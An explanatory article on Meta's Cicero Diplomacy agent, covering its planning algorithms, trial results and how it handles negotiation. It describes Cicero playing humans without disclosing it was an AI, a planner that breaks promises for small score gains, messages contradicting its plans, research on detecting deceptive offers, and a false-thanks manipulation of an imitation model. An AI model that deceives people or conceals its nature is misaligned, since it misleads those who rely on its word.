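# Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing AI: planning anchored to human play, and alliances that last one game

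## The game of Diplomacy and what Cicero achieved in it

Cicero is an AI system that plays the board game Diplomacy. Researchers at Meta built it and entered it in an online league of human players in 2022. Diplomacy is a seven-player game of conquest played mostly through private conversation, in which players propose deals and make promises they may break. Cicero held these conversations in ordinary English and scored far better than the average player in the league. In late 2022, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues presented it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* as the first AI agent to reach human-level performance in the game. It has two main parts, a planner that chooses moves while staying close to the way humans play, and a language model (a program that produces text) that writes messages to fit the planned moves.

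Programs had already beaten top human players at chess, Go and poker, but those games are purely adversarial, so a program gains nothing by talking to its opponents. The rules of Diplomacy make talking to other players very useful.

### How the game works

Allan Calhamer devised Diplomacy in 1954 and published it in 1959. The board is a map of Europe just before the First World War, divided into 75 regions, and each player runs one of seven powers: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Thirty-four of the regions are supply centres, and each centre a player controls sustains one army or fleet. Russia starts with four centres and the other powers with three each. Players usually take the remaining twelve within the first few moves. After that, a player can gain a centre only by taking it from another player. A player who controls 18 centres, a majority, wins outright.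 The game uses no dice, and the only luck is in which power each player gets.

Each game year has a spring turn and a fall turn. A turn begins with negotiation, and then every player secretly writes one order for each of their units. All orders take effect simultaneously. After the fall turn, players add or remove units to match the number of centres they control. Players can freely exchange private messages in full-press Diplomacy, while in the no-press variant they only submit orders.

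According to Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), players may say anything they wish during negotiation, and even written agreements are not binding. Because orders take effect at the same time, a player learns whether an ally kept a promise only after committing their own units.

Negotiation matters because a player cannot get far alone. Every unit has a strength of one, and a region can hold only one unit. When a lone army attacks a region occupied by another lone army, the strengths are equal and neither moves. To advance, the attacker needs support, an order that adds one unit's strength to another's move or defence. The supporting unit must itself be able to reach the region in question, and it cannot move that turn.

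Wizards of the Coast give an example in which a French army in Marseilles attacks a German army in Burgundy, with support from a second French army in Gascony. The attack has a strength of two against one, so the German army has to retreat and the army from Marseilles takes Burgundy. A German army in Munich, which borders Burgundy, could have prevented this by supporting the defender. The strengths would then have been two against two, and every unit would have stayed put. An attack on Gascony from a region other than Burgundy would also have saved Burgundy, because even an unsuccessful attack on a supporting unit cuts its support, unless the attack comes from the region at which the support is aimed. The army from Marseilles would then have been attacking alone.

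If the army in Gascony were replaced by an English army in Belgium, which also borders Burgundy, England could support the French attack, and its support would count as much as France's own. But France would have to ask for it and name the precise move, because a support order fails if it does not match what the supported unit does. England would probably want something in return. If England secretly ordered its army to hold instead, the French attack would fail, and France would find out at the same time as everyone else.

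A power with three or four units and several neighbours can rarely gain a two-to-one advantage on one border without pulling units from another. A neighbour's promise not to attack can therefore be worth as much as active help. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that players often cannot make effective progress against others alone and have to negotiate agreements or temporary alliances.

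Lying is legal in Diplomacy and sometimes helps the liar, but it also has consequences before the game ends. Renegade Game Studios' *Quick Start Rules*, a 2023 introduction from the game's publisher, warns newcomers that a player who lies consistently will end up without willing allies. So even a player who cares only about the current game has some reason to be reliable, at least while there are turns left in which an ally might be useful.

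### Scoring a game that nobody wins

Outright wins are uncommon. Many games end in an agreed draw, and tournaments often stop play at a fixed date and divide the points. In Cicero's trial, games ended after the game year 1908, which allows at most sixteen rounds of negotiation. An outright winner would have taken 100% of the score. Otherwise the league used sum-of-squares scoring, in which a player's share is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of everybody's squares:

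share of player *i* = *c*ᵢ² / (*c*₁² + *c*₂² + … + *c*₇²)

Suppose the seven players finish with 12, 8, 6, 4, 3, 1 and 0 centres. The squares of these numbers are 144, 64, 36, 16, 9, 1 and 0, which add up to 270. The leader has 35% of the centres but gets 144/270, or 53%, of the score. The player with 8 centres gets 24%, and the player with one centre gets less than half a percent.

A player's score also depends on how the other centres are divided. The same 12 centres earn only 37% if two rivals hold 11 each, but 64% if six rivals hold 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3. A leader therefore benefits from keeping the opposition divided, and may gain from supporting a weak neighbour that a stronger one is about to eliminate.

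Many of the humans in the league seem not to have played with sum-of-squares scoring in mind. captainmeme (2022), who organises webDiplomacy's blitz league, wrote in the forum thread *A New PPSC?* in September, during Cicero's trial, that the league had attracted many new players and that people lacked the time or motivation to calculate their sum-of-squares score. According to captainmeme, most of them tried to collect as many centres as possible, or to survive if they were doing badly. This is one organiser's impression, but it matters for interpreting the results.

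### Some terms from machine learning

A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. In Diplomacy, an action is a complete set of orders for all of a player's units, so a policy for France in the first spring might give one set of orders a 20% probability, another 15%, and so on down a long list.

A *value function* is a learned estimate of the final score a player can expect from a given position. It lets a program compare moves without playing the game to the end.

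*Self-play* is training in which a system learns by playing against copies of itself. This training needs no human examples, and it doesn't guarantee that the system will play in a way humans would recognise.

*Behavioural cloning* means training a model to predict what humans did in recorded games. A model trained this way picks up human habits, including bad ones.

An *episode* is the unit over which a system is scored. For Cicero, an episode is one game of Diplomacy.

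### The trial of 2022

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in the blitz league on webDiplomacy.net, a site where people play Diplomacy online. In blitz games, players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, compared with the fifteen allowed by the boxed game's rulebook, and a whole game took less than two hours. Cicero played each game with six humans, and met 82 different people in total. It sent 5,277 messages, or about 132 per game.

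Cicero's mean score was 25.8%. Bakhtin and colleagues compare this with its opponents' average of 12.4%, and Meta's public summary leads with the claim that Cicero achieved "more than double the average score of the human players". The claim is true, but the opponents' average follows from Cicero's, because the seven scores in a game always sum to 100%. If Cicero averages 25.8%, the six humans share the remaining 74.2%, which is 12.4% each on average. Any player who averages more than 25% has more than double the average of the other six.

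The fairer baseline is one seventh, or 14.3%, the average score each player would get if all seven were equally skilled. Brown and colleagues also use it when they report simulated games between different versions of the program. Cicero scored about 1.8 times this baseline, which is still a large margin over 40 games.

By raw average score, Cicero came tenth of 83 participants, itself included. Six of the nine people above it had played only one game, and scores for a single game vary widely under sum-of-squares scoring, so it makes sense to set a minimum number of games. The two highest averages in the league, both about 49%, came from people who played once, as did nearly all the scores of zero. Among the 46 participants who played more than once, the score table in the supplement puts Cicero fourth, which is the source of the headline "top 10%". Among the 19 who played five games or more,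 it came second, behind a person who averaged 35.1% over eleven games. Cicero ranks close to the top tenth of the field whichever cut-off is used.

Cicero also won an eight-game tournament within the league, though the ranking rule weakens this as evidence of skill. Each of the 21 participants could play up to six games, and the organisers ranked them by the average of their best three. This favoured participants who played often, because they had more results to choose from, and only six played five or more games.

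"Human-level" here is relative to the players in a fast online league with many newcomers. Cicero did better than most of them and less well than at least one regular. Some of its margin may also have come from its planner's value function, which estimated the score itself, while many opponents, if the league's organiser is right, simply counted centres. It is impossible to tell from the trial how much this contributed.

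Time pressure probably helped Cicero too. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans or misdescribed the board. They suspect that people didn't draw conclusions from these mistakes because they were under time pressure and because humans make similar ones. They expect formats with longer negotiations, where players discuss their plans in more detail, to be harder.

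### What the opponents knew

Cicero's opponents did not know they were playing against a machine. webDiplomacy notifies its users that the site has taken part in AI research and that some game modes let them play against AI agents, but Meta's researchers did not tell the players in any particular game that one of the seven was Cicero.

Brown and colleagues give two reasons for not disclosing that Cicero was an AI. They wanted to see whether it could pass as a human among people who had no cause to look for a program. They also thought disclosure would spoil the measurement, because players would try to work out which power was the AI and then favour it or shun it. In their earlier experiments with no-press Diplomacy, some players said they had tried to identify the program so they could attack it. Since everyone in Diplomacy needs help from others, even an excellent player could lose if the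 other six were hostile to it for being an AI.

During the 40 games, nobody sent a message suggesting that they thought Cicero was an AI. After one game, one person said in the chat that they suspected one of Cicero's accounts was a bot, but the suspicion did not spread through the league. After the experiments, the researchers told all participants about Cicero, asked for consent to publish their interactions with it, and gave them a way to contact the team.

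Because of the secrecy, the trial measured only how well Cicero won cooperation from people who assumed it was human. The researchers' reason for keeping quiet suggests that they expected people to treat an ally differently if they knew it was a program.

Even so, a player can hardly average 25.8% in this game without much help, or at least restraint, from neighbouring players. Cicero obtained it with a planner that estimated scores at the end of the current game and assigned no value to anything afterwards. People who are good at winning allies usually have more at stake, such as friendships they want to keep or a reputation they will need later. The skill may depend on such lasting concerns, or it may only happen to accompany them in humans.

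## Planning that stays close to human play

Cicero's planner chooses a move by weighing both the score it is likely to earn and how often people make that move in similar positions. Meta's researchers adopted this design after an earlier bot, trained only on games against itself, cooperated badly with almost everyone except its own copies. They developed the method on no-press Diplomacy.

### Why self-play is enough for chess but not for Diplomacy

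Chess, Go and two-player poker are zero-sum games for two players, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In such games, sound self-play algorithms converge to an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. An equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, choosing each option at random a third of the time breaks even on average, however the opponent plays. If a game has several equilibria, they all give the same guarantee, so a program can learn any of them and doesn't need to know anything about people.

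The seven scores in Diplomacy also add up to a constant, but two players can both gain while a third loses, and then the best move for one depends on what the other does. Suppose France has an army in Burgundy and its ally England has one in Ruhr, while Germany has armies in Munich and Belgium. France can attack either German army with English support. If France attacks Munich while England supports an attack on Belgium, the support adds nothing and the attack fails. In this example, each ally might expect 20% of the final score if their orders match and 14% if they don't.

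"Always Munich" and "always Belgium" are then both stable conventions, since a player does best by picking whatever their ally always picks. Two copies of one program will settle on one of these in training and match every time. But the program will never match humans who have settled on the other, and more training against itself won't help.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give language as the clearest example of self-play failing to reach human conventions. A program that learned to communicate only with copies of itself would almost certainly not arrive at English, even with infinite computing power. Self-play works in some games with more than two players, such as six-player poker, but the Cicero team suggest this is because poker offers few opportunities to cooperate.

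### DORA

The evidence that this happens in Diplomacy comes from DORA, a bot trained without any human games (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021, *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*). A player in Diplomacy often has more than 10²⁰ legal sets of orders, far too many to compare. DORA uses one neural network to propose a short list of order sets for each player and another to estimate the value of the positions they lead to. An equilibrium-finding procedure then works out how the players would choose from these lists, and both networks train on the result. To find good moves missing from a list, DORA takes a promising set of orders, changes those for the units around one random spot on the map, and keeps the variant if it does better.

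The researchers first tested DORA on a two-player version of the game, France against Austria, which keeps the full map and rules. They let top players of this variant practise against the bot as much as they liked. DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria and averaged 73% in its 13 games as France, the much harder side. Its overall average was 87%, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. However, opponents that the researchers trained specifically to exploit DORA won 86% to 90% of their games against it, so it was still some way from a true equilibrium.

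The seven-player results look very different. In each test below, one bot played against six copies of another, so an equal share is again 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier Meta program that combines networks trained on human games with a one-turn search. The "human-start bot" used DORA's general training method but began from networks trained on human games, and its list of candidate moves stayed human-like during training.

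| One copy of | With six copies of | Score of the single bot |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-start bot | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-start bot | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-start bot | 2.2% |

SearchBot was nearly wiped out when it played among six copies of DORA, which suggests that DORA was not simply a weak player. The two training runs are stronger evidence. They used the same algorithm and differed only in their random starting point, yet each did badly among copies of the other, as one would expect if each had settled on its own conventions.

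DORA had some success against six copies of DipNet, a bot that only imitates humans. It scored 22.8%, though SearchBot scored 49.4% against the same opponents. DORA later averaged 13% over 50 games with people, slightly below an equal share. One of three experts who reviewed those games thought it misjudged what humans were likely to do and failed to account for vindictiveness. But another saw easily avoidable blunders even when it was working alone, so incompatible conventions probably don't explain all of its trouble with humans.

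### Why copying people falls short too

A bot that plays whatever a behavioural-cloning model predicts shares people's conventions, but it tends to play worse than the people it learned from. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives examples from several games. The strongest of the Maia chess programs learned from players rated 1900 to 1999, yet it plays clearly below that level except in very fast games. Go programs that imitate top experts and masters have not risen above the middle of the expert range on online servers.

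The exception for fast chess suggests a reason. Strong players calculate ahead when they have time, and a network that outputs a move immediately doesn't do this. In fast games, humans can't calculate much either.

Another option is to use the cloned model to predict the other players and train a bot to score as highly as possible against it. But the clone makes blunders that people would not make, and the bot learns to rely on them. Meta's researchers built such a bot, BRBot, and it did fairly well with humans, but two of the three experts rated its cooperation as poor, and one complained of nonsensical support orders.

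Starting self-play from a human-trained network helps, as the human-start bot's 36.3% shows, but nothing then stops the policy from drifting away from human play. In Bakhtin and colleagues' later experiments, bots that were not kept close to human play during training predicted human moves less accurately the longer they trained.

### piKL: a price on departing from human play

The planning algorithm piKL, which Jacob and colleagues introduced, keeps that tie in place during planning. It starts from an anchor policy τ, a network trained by behavioural cloning, and penalises each player's policy π for departing from it. The measure of departure is the KL divergence:

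KL(π, τ) = Σ π(*a*) · log( π(*a*) / τ(*a*) ), summed over all actions *a*

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. It grows large when π gives a high probability to actions that are rare under τ. If people choose an action 70% of the time and a policy always chooses it, the divergence is log(1/0.7), or about 0.36 with natural logarithms. If people choose the action only 10% of the time, the divergence is about 2.30. Giving any probability to an action that has zero probability under τ would make the divergence infinite, so piKL never plays such an action.

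Each player's utility in piKL is the expected score minus this penalty:

*U*(π) = *u*(π) − λ · KL(π, τ)

Here *u*(π) is the score the player can expect, given the other players' policies and the value function. The anchor strength λ sets how heavily departures from human play are penalized. At λ = 0 only the score counts, and as λ grows the best policy approaches the anchor.

For fixed opponents, the policy that maximises this utility has a simple form. Let *Q*(*a*) be the expected score of action *a*. Then

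π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) · exp( *Q*(*a*) / λ )

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. To derive this, note that at the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another can't raise the utility. The quantity *Q*(*a*) − λ · log(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)) must therefore be the same for every action, and solving for π(*a*) gives the formula. In other words, piKL takes the human odds between two actions and multiplies them by the exponential of their difference in score, divided by λ.

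In a real game the opponents aren't fixed, because they are also planning. piKL treats each turn as a small game of its own and goes through it many times. In Jacob and colleagues' Diplomacy version, the game contains up to 30 likely order sets for each player, which come from the imitation network. On each pass, the algorithm computes every action's expected score against the other players' policies so far and applies the formula. It then averages the result into the running policy:

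new average = (*t* − 1)/*t* · old average + 1/*t* · latest policy

On the hundredth pass, the latest policy counts for 1% of the average. Averaging prevents endless cycles in which each player switches to a reply to the other's last switch. (The original version samples the opponents' actions and adds a smoothing term that fades over the passes, but it approaches the same formula.)

### A worked example

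Suppose France has three possible sets of orders and the other players' policies are fixed. The anchor probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the expected scores are 0.14, 0.16 and 0.20. The expected score is lowest for the most common human choice and highest for the rarest.

| λ | Policy | Expected score | KL from the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| anchor only | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.150 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.68, 0.21, 0.12 | 0.151 | 0.002 |
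| 0.03 | 0.38, 0.21, 0.40 | 0.168 | 0.35 |
| 0.003 | almost 0, almost 0, almost 1 | 0.200 | 2.30 |

At λ = 0.3, always playing the third action would incur a penalty of 0.3 × 2.30, or 0.69, to gain 0.05 in score, so the policy hardly moves from the anchor. At λ = 0.003, the penalty is only 0.007. The third action becomes more likely than the first when λ falls below about 0.031. Since all these scores lie between 0 and 1, human habit determines the choice at λ = 0.003 only between actions of nearly equal value.

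The attack on Munich or Belgium shows how a strong enough anchor leads allies to coordinate on the choice human players usually make. Suppose human players in both positions choose Munich 80% of the time. At λ = 0.03, applying the formula repeatedly to both allies leads each to choose Munich about 96% of the time, even if both start at Belgium. At λ = 0.003, the anchor is too weak to move a pair that starts at Belgium, so either choice can persist.

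### What convergence guarantees

In the Cicero paper, Bakhtin and colleagues write that piKL provably converges to an equilibrium under the modified utility. Each player there maximises their score minus the penalty, so the equilibrium need not be the best available by score alone. The strongest proofs also apply only to two-player zero-sum games. For these games, Jacob and colleagues show that the averaged policies approach an equilibrium of the penalised game, which is close to an equilibrium of the original game when λ is small.

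With seven players, the proofs establish a weaker property called "no regret". Over many passes, a player's average penalised utility comes close to what the best single policy would have earned against the same opponents' moves. This doesn't guarantee that the players have found the only stable outcome, or the one people would reach.

Jacob and colleagues also prove that piKL's policy stays within a certain distance of the anchor in any game, but the bound is loose. For scores between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.1, it allows a KL divergence of 10. A policy could always play a move that people choose only once in 22,000 times and still meet this bound. The theorem shows that λ controls the distance, but researchers still have to measure how human-like the resulting play is.

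No theorem guarantees that piKL's inputs are good. If the value function misjudges a position, or the best move is missing from the 30 candidates, piKL will still converge, but to a bad plan. Real opponents don't run piKL, so the case for using it to predict their play rests on experiments.

### Different players, different anchor strengths

Using a single λ assumes that all players balance habit against calculation in the same way. DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL) uses a range of values instead. On each pass, the algorithm draws a random λ for each player and uses it to compute that player's policy. Each λ can represent a type of player. A high-λ player does roughly what people usually do, while a low-λ player finds the best move, however unusual. Since a player could be any of these types, the algorithm plans for a mixture of them.

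In the 2022 experiments, Bakhtin and colleagues gave equal weight to λ values of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 on most turns. For the three actions in the worked example, this mixture predicts probabilities of about 16% for the common but poor first action, 6% for the second and 78% for the third. A single λ of 0.003 would give the first action a probability of about one in 70 million. A planner using only that value would rely entirely on its opponent finding the best move, even though people in that position usually play something else.

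The agent itself then plays with the lowest value, λ = 0.0001. It already allows for human weaknesses when it models the other players, and copying those weaknesses in its own moves would lose points. It doesn't model everyone with a low λ because that could lead it to conventions that people don't share, as happened with DORA. The other players don't know that the agent is a low-λ type, so the planning stage still draws its λ from the full range, and the agent uses the low value only when it picks its move. On the opening turn, the agent instead plays with λ = 0.01 and models everyone with higher values than usual, which makes its openings more varied and more human-looking.

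Cicero follows the same principle. It uses a smaller λ for choosing its own move (0.003) than for predicting other players' moves, and its anchor policy also depends on the conversation.

### Prediction and strength

Jacob and colleagues tested whether piKL could be both human-like and strong. To measure human-likeness, they checked how often its most likely order for a unit matched the human player's in 226 no-press games held out from training. To measure strength, they played each version in 700 games against six copies of the imitation policy.

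With the anchor penalty's weight set to λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than searches without the penalty and predicted human orders about 6% more accurately. So a small penalty improved playing strength, and a larger one improved accuracy further but lowered the score somewhat. DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders, and the human-start bot predicted 37.8%.

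In chess and Go, the researchers used a standard tree search with a similar built-in pull towards a human-trained policy. Adding this search predicted human moves more accurately than imitation alone, raising accuracy from 53.2% to 54.3% for chess players rated around 1900 and from 57.8% to 58.5% for Go professionals. The gains are small, but they support the idea that strong players rely partly on calculation that imitation misses. In Diplomacy, piKL matched the imitation policy's accuracy without clearly exceeding it.

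The penalty's benefit to playing strength is less certain. In a mixed pool of eight bots, piKL averaged 32.9%, against 31.3% for a similar search without the penalty and 7.9% for the imitation policy. With a standard error of 0.7 points on each score, the lead over the unpenalised search could be due to chance. The unpenalised search also drew its candidate moves and value function from human games. Most of the gain over imitation in this pool came from search rather than the penalty.

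### Diplodocus and the 200-game tournament

Jacob and colleagues had used piKL only when choosing a move, with a value function trained on human games. The next bot, Diplodocus, used DiL-piKL during self-play as well. On every turn, each of the seven players' policies was penalized for departing from a fixed human anchor. The researchers had trained this anchor on about 46,000 games from webDiplomacy, using only the moves of the top-rated half of players. The resulting value function estimates what a position is worth if everyone goes on to play both competently and in a human way, whereas one learned from DORA's games would estimate what it is worth if everyone goes on to play like DORA.

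Diplodocus-Low was trained with player types at λ = 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with types at 0.01 and 0.1. In a varied population of bots, Diplodocus-Low scored 29%, Diplodocus-High 28%, BRBot 18% and DORA 13%, each with a standard error of about one percentage point.

The researchers then ran a no-press tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six humans and one of four bots, and each bot played 50 games. Players knew that one participant was an AI but not which one. To discourage collusion, the researchers paid them an hourly wage instead of awarding prizes. The ranks below cover the 43 participants with at least five games and are based on Elo, a rating that adjusts for the strength of the opponents and the power played.

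| Participant | Rank | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Best human | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

Diplodocus clearly belongs with the strong players in this field. The margins of error (one standard error each) are too wide to say more, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament does not show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or even clearly better than BRBot. The contractor who ran the games also ended many of the first 80 or so too early. The case for Diplodocus over BRBot therefore rests mainly on the games among bots, where the gap was about ten points. Both Diplodocus versions outscored DORA by a wide margin in the tournament and in the games among bots. This is the comparison that bears on self-play, because DORA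 had the same kind of network and a similar training procedure but no human anchor.

### Human-like, compatible with humans, and sharing human values

These results let us distinguish three easily confused properties. A bot is *human-like* if it makes the moves people make, which prediction accuracy measures. It is *compatible with humans* if it does well when playing with them, which its score in games with people measures. It has *human values* if it cares about what people care about, which neither test measures.

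The imitation policy is human-like but not very effective. Diplodocus-Low does well among people even though the anchor has almost no effect on its own choices, since it plays nearly every turn at λ = 0.0001. It is compatible with human players mostly because it predicts other players well and uses a value function that assumes human-like play.

The three experts compared the bots without knowing which was which, and their answers also separate the first two properties. One expert called Diplodocus-High the most human-like of the four, "A boring human, but a human nonetheless", but least wanted to work with it. This expert preferred Diplodocus-Low as an ally, but noticed that it seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn and so sometimes wasted the groundwork it had laid. Each of the other two chose one bot as both the most human-like and the most attractive ally, but they chose different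 bots. All three preferred a version of Diplodocus as a partner, though this is limited evidence because there were only three experts and each saw different games.

The utility in piKL has two terms, the player's own expected score and the distance from the anchor. Neither gives any weight to an ally's result or to keeping promises. Loyalty and revenge affect the anchor only through how often people in a given position support or attack a neighbour, whatever longer-term stakes may have produced those habits. The value function can account for retaliation later in the game, but only as a loss of points.

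To see how much restraint the anchor adds, suppose that people in some position support their ally 70% of the time and attack them 10% of the time. The penalty gives support an advantage of λ times log 7. At Cicero's λ of 0.003, this is about 0.006, so the planner will choose the attack over support once the attack's estimated score is more than 0.6 percentage points higher. At Diplodocus's λ of 0.0001, a difference of 0.02 percentage points is enough.

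## How Cicero plans from a conversation

Diplodocus predicted people's moves from the board alone. In full-press Diplomacy, people's moves also depend on what they have told each other, so Cicero's anchor policy takes in its conversations as well as the position. DiL-piKL starts from this anchor to predict the other players' moves, and Cicero then picks its own move in response. Cicero replans whenever it sends or receives a message and submits its latest plan when the turn ends.

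### From messages to a list of likely moves

The anchor is a language model that outputs orders instead of messages. Bakhtin and colleagues first trained it to predict the messages Diplomacy players write to each other, which gave it a better starting point for interpreting their conversations, and then to predict the orders that followed. Its input is text containing the messages so far, the recent orders, the current position and a player's rating.

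Each training example included only the messages that one player had sent or received, but the model had to predict the orders of all seven players. Cicero faces the same problem in a game. If it plays England, it has to predict Turkey's orders without seeing the messages between Turkey and Russia.

The planner draws up a short list of order sets for each player. It samples 30 sets from the anchor and up to 1,024 from a second policy. The second policy is much faster because it ignores dialogue, and it includes unusual but strong moves discovered through self-play training. The planner takes the 30 most likely of these samples and uses the anchor to calculate the probability of each given the conversation. Of the 60 sets, it keeps the 35 to which the anchor gives the highest probability.

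The self-play policy can add good moves to the list that people rarely find. But the final cut depends on the anchor, so a move that seems very unlikely after the conversation can still drop out, however good it is.

### Why Cicero predicts each player separately

In no-press Diplomacy, one run of DiL-piKL can cover all seven players, who adjust to each other's policies on every pass. This works because they all see the same board and the same past orders. With private conversations, players no longer have the same information. Suppose Cicero, playing Italy, discusses a move to Venice with Austria. In a single run for all seven players, the simulated France would adjust its moves to this plan, even though the real France has never heard of it. Cicero might then give up a good plan because the simulated France prepared for it.

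Cicero therefore runs DiL-piKL six times, once with each of the other players. In the run with France, the anchors for both players reflect only the conversation between Italy and France. Each run makes 256 passes, and each pass has five steps:

1. Draw an anchor strength λ for Cicero and another for the other player.
2. Draw a set of orders for each of them from their piKL policies at those strengths.
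3. Use the self-play policy to fill in orders for the remaining five players, given the two sets already drawn.
4. Simulate the turn and apply the value function to the position that results.
5. Use the estimated scores to update the policies of Cicero and the other player.

The anchor strengths are six values between 0.001 and 0.3, each about three times the one before. Cicero scales them up in volatile positions, where the estimated scores vary a lot from one simulated turn to the next. The researchers had noticed informally that people seem less sensitive to a given difference in score when the outcome is very uncertain. Like Diplodocus, Cicero uses higher values on the first turn, ten times the usual ones.

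Cicero has no separate step for deciding whether someone is lying. A promise raises the probability of the promised move in the anchor, and DiL-piKL then adjusts this probability according to what the other player would gain by doing something else. Suppose England has promised to leave the English Channel, and the anchor gives a 90% probability to leaving and 10% to staying. With the six standard anchor strengths, and with Cicero's own move held fixed, the prediction changes as follows:

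| England's gain in final score from staying | Predicted chance that England stays |
|---|---|
| −1 percentage point | 5% |
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 percentage point | 39% |
| 5 percentage points | 60% |

If England would gain one percentage point by breaking a promise, the predicted chance that it does so roughly quadruples. Even when the gain is five points, Cicero predicts a 40% chance that England will keep its word, because the high-λ player types stay close to the anchor.

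### Joining the predictions

Predicting each of the six other players separately misses any coordination between them. Two of them may have agreed on a joint attack in messages that Cicero can't see. Suppose Cicero, playing Austria, has an army in Munich. France has an army in Burgundy that can attack either Munich or Ruhr, and a German army in Kiel can support either attack. The separate runs predict a 70% chance that Germany supports an attack on Munich and a 60% chance that France attacks Munich. If France and Germany chose independently, their orders would match only 54% of the time, but if they have been talking, their orders will probably match much more often.

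The self-play policy can estimate how much more often, because it predicts the orders of all players jointly. Cicero draws 1,000 combinations of orders from its separate predictions and gives each combination a weight:

weight = probability of the whole combination ÷ product of the probabilities of each player's orders

Both probabilities come from the self-play policy. The weight is above 1 for orders that tend to occur together and below 1 for orders that rarely do. Cicero then rescales the weights so that the probabilities add up to 1. This technique is called importance sampling.

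Suppose that, under the self-play policy, France and Germany are each equally likely to choose either target but choose the same one 90% of the time. Each matching pair then has a weight of 0.45/0.25 = 1.8, and each mismatched pair has a weight of 0.05/0.25 = 0.2.

| Germany supports an attack on | France attacks | Separate predictions | Weight | Joint prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | Munich | 42% | 1.8 | 71% |
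| Munich | Ruhr | 28% | 0.2 | 5% |
| Ruhr | Munich | 18% | 0.2 | 3% |
| Ruhr | Ruhr | 12% | 1.8 | 20% |

Cicero's army in Munich can hold off an attack by France alone but not one with German support. The risk of a supported attack is 42% under the separate predictions and 71% under the joint prediction. The difference could easily determine whether the army needs help.

### Choosing a move

Cicero now picks the set of orders *a* with the highest value of

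*u*(*a*) + λ · log τ(*a*), with λ = 0.003

where *u*(*a*) is the expected score against the joint prediction and τ(*a*) is the probability of the orders under the anchor. This is the same set of orders that would get the highest probability under the piKL formula.

The second term pulls Cicero slightly towards moves that fit its conversations. If the anchor assigns 60% probability to the orders Cicero has been discussing and 1% to an alternative, Cicero chooses the alternative only if its value is at least about 1.2 percentage points higher. When two plans have similar values, Cicero usually does what its messages led people to expect.

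Blitz games leave little time for this, because Cicero needs 10 to 30 seconds to produce a message. The researchers gave each of the six conversations its own machine and used another to keep the orders up to date. When Cicero has already sent a message that turn, it sometimes adds ten new samples for each player who has written since, instead of starting its lists again. A message from England interrupts only the machine that writes to England, so the other five may work for a while from slightly outdated information about what players have said.

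### Three replies to a peace offer

Bakhtin and colleagues use an example position to show the effect of dialogue. Cicero, playing France, is fighting England, although both would benefit from stopping. Cicero has just offered peace so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. The researchers then compare three possible replies from England.

In the friendliest conversation, England agrees to leave the English Channel if the French fleet goes back to the North Atlantic. Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw to the North Sea. It pulls its fleet back as agreed and starts moving its armies away from the coast.

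If England instead refuses, saying that France has been fighting it all game and might betray it, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance that England will attack. Cicero's fleet then attacks Edinburgh, and its armies stay on the coast to defend.

England could also try to exploit the offer by promising to leave the Channel only if France moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero still withdraws its fleet to the North Atlantic, but it keeps the armies where they are because the value function rates France's position as too vulnerable without them.

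The example shows that the planner can respond to what people write. The researchers picked the position to illustrate this, so we can't infer from it how often Cicero responds so sensibly.

Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used Cicero's value function to look for bad offers more directly. They calculate three quantities for a proposal, which are easy to apply to England's demand for Kiel and Holland:

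- The *bait* is what France would gain by moving its armies if England really left the Channel.
- The *switch* is how much worse France would do, having moved its armies, if England followed another plan instead of keeping its promise.
- The *edge* is what England would gain from France's compliance if England had never meant to leave.

Large values for all three suggest that the offer is too good to be true. The researchers trained a classifier on these quantities and the text of the messages, then tested it on 1,000 messages from human games, 80 of which the senders had marked as lies. About 95% of the messages it flagged were lies. When the researchers asked a general language model to judge messages directly, it flagged nearly half of them as deceptive. The classifier also used the text, so its performance can't be attributed to the value function alone. Cicero doesn't calculate these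 three quantities itself, but its planner compares the same kinds of outcomes when it estimates what each player would gain from different orders.

### A false thank-you

A model that only imitates people is easy to manipulate. Bakhtin and colleagues tested their imitation model on a position in which England could convoy an army to Norway, meaning a fleet would carry it across the sea. This was the natural continuation of England's opening, and the model gave it a probability of about 94%. Russia would have much preferred the army to go to Belgium. England had not agreed to that, but when the researchers added a message from Russia saying "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!", the model gave a convoy to Belgium a probability of 85%.

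The researchers explain that people mostly send such messages when there really has been an agreement. The agreement causes both the thanks and the move, so the two occur together in the recorded games. A model that learns only correlations will predict the move from the thanks alone. *CICERO* (2022), Meta's public announcement of the system, gives a similar example, in which a player gets an imitation agent to abandon Paris by saying they are glad it agreed to leave.

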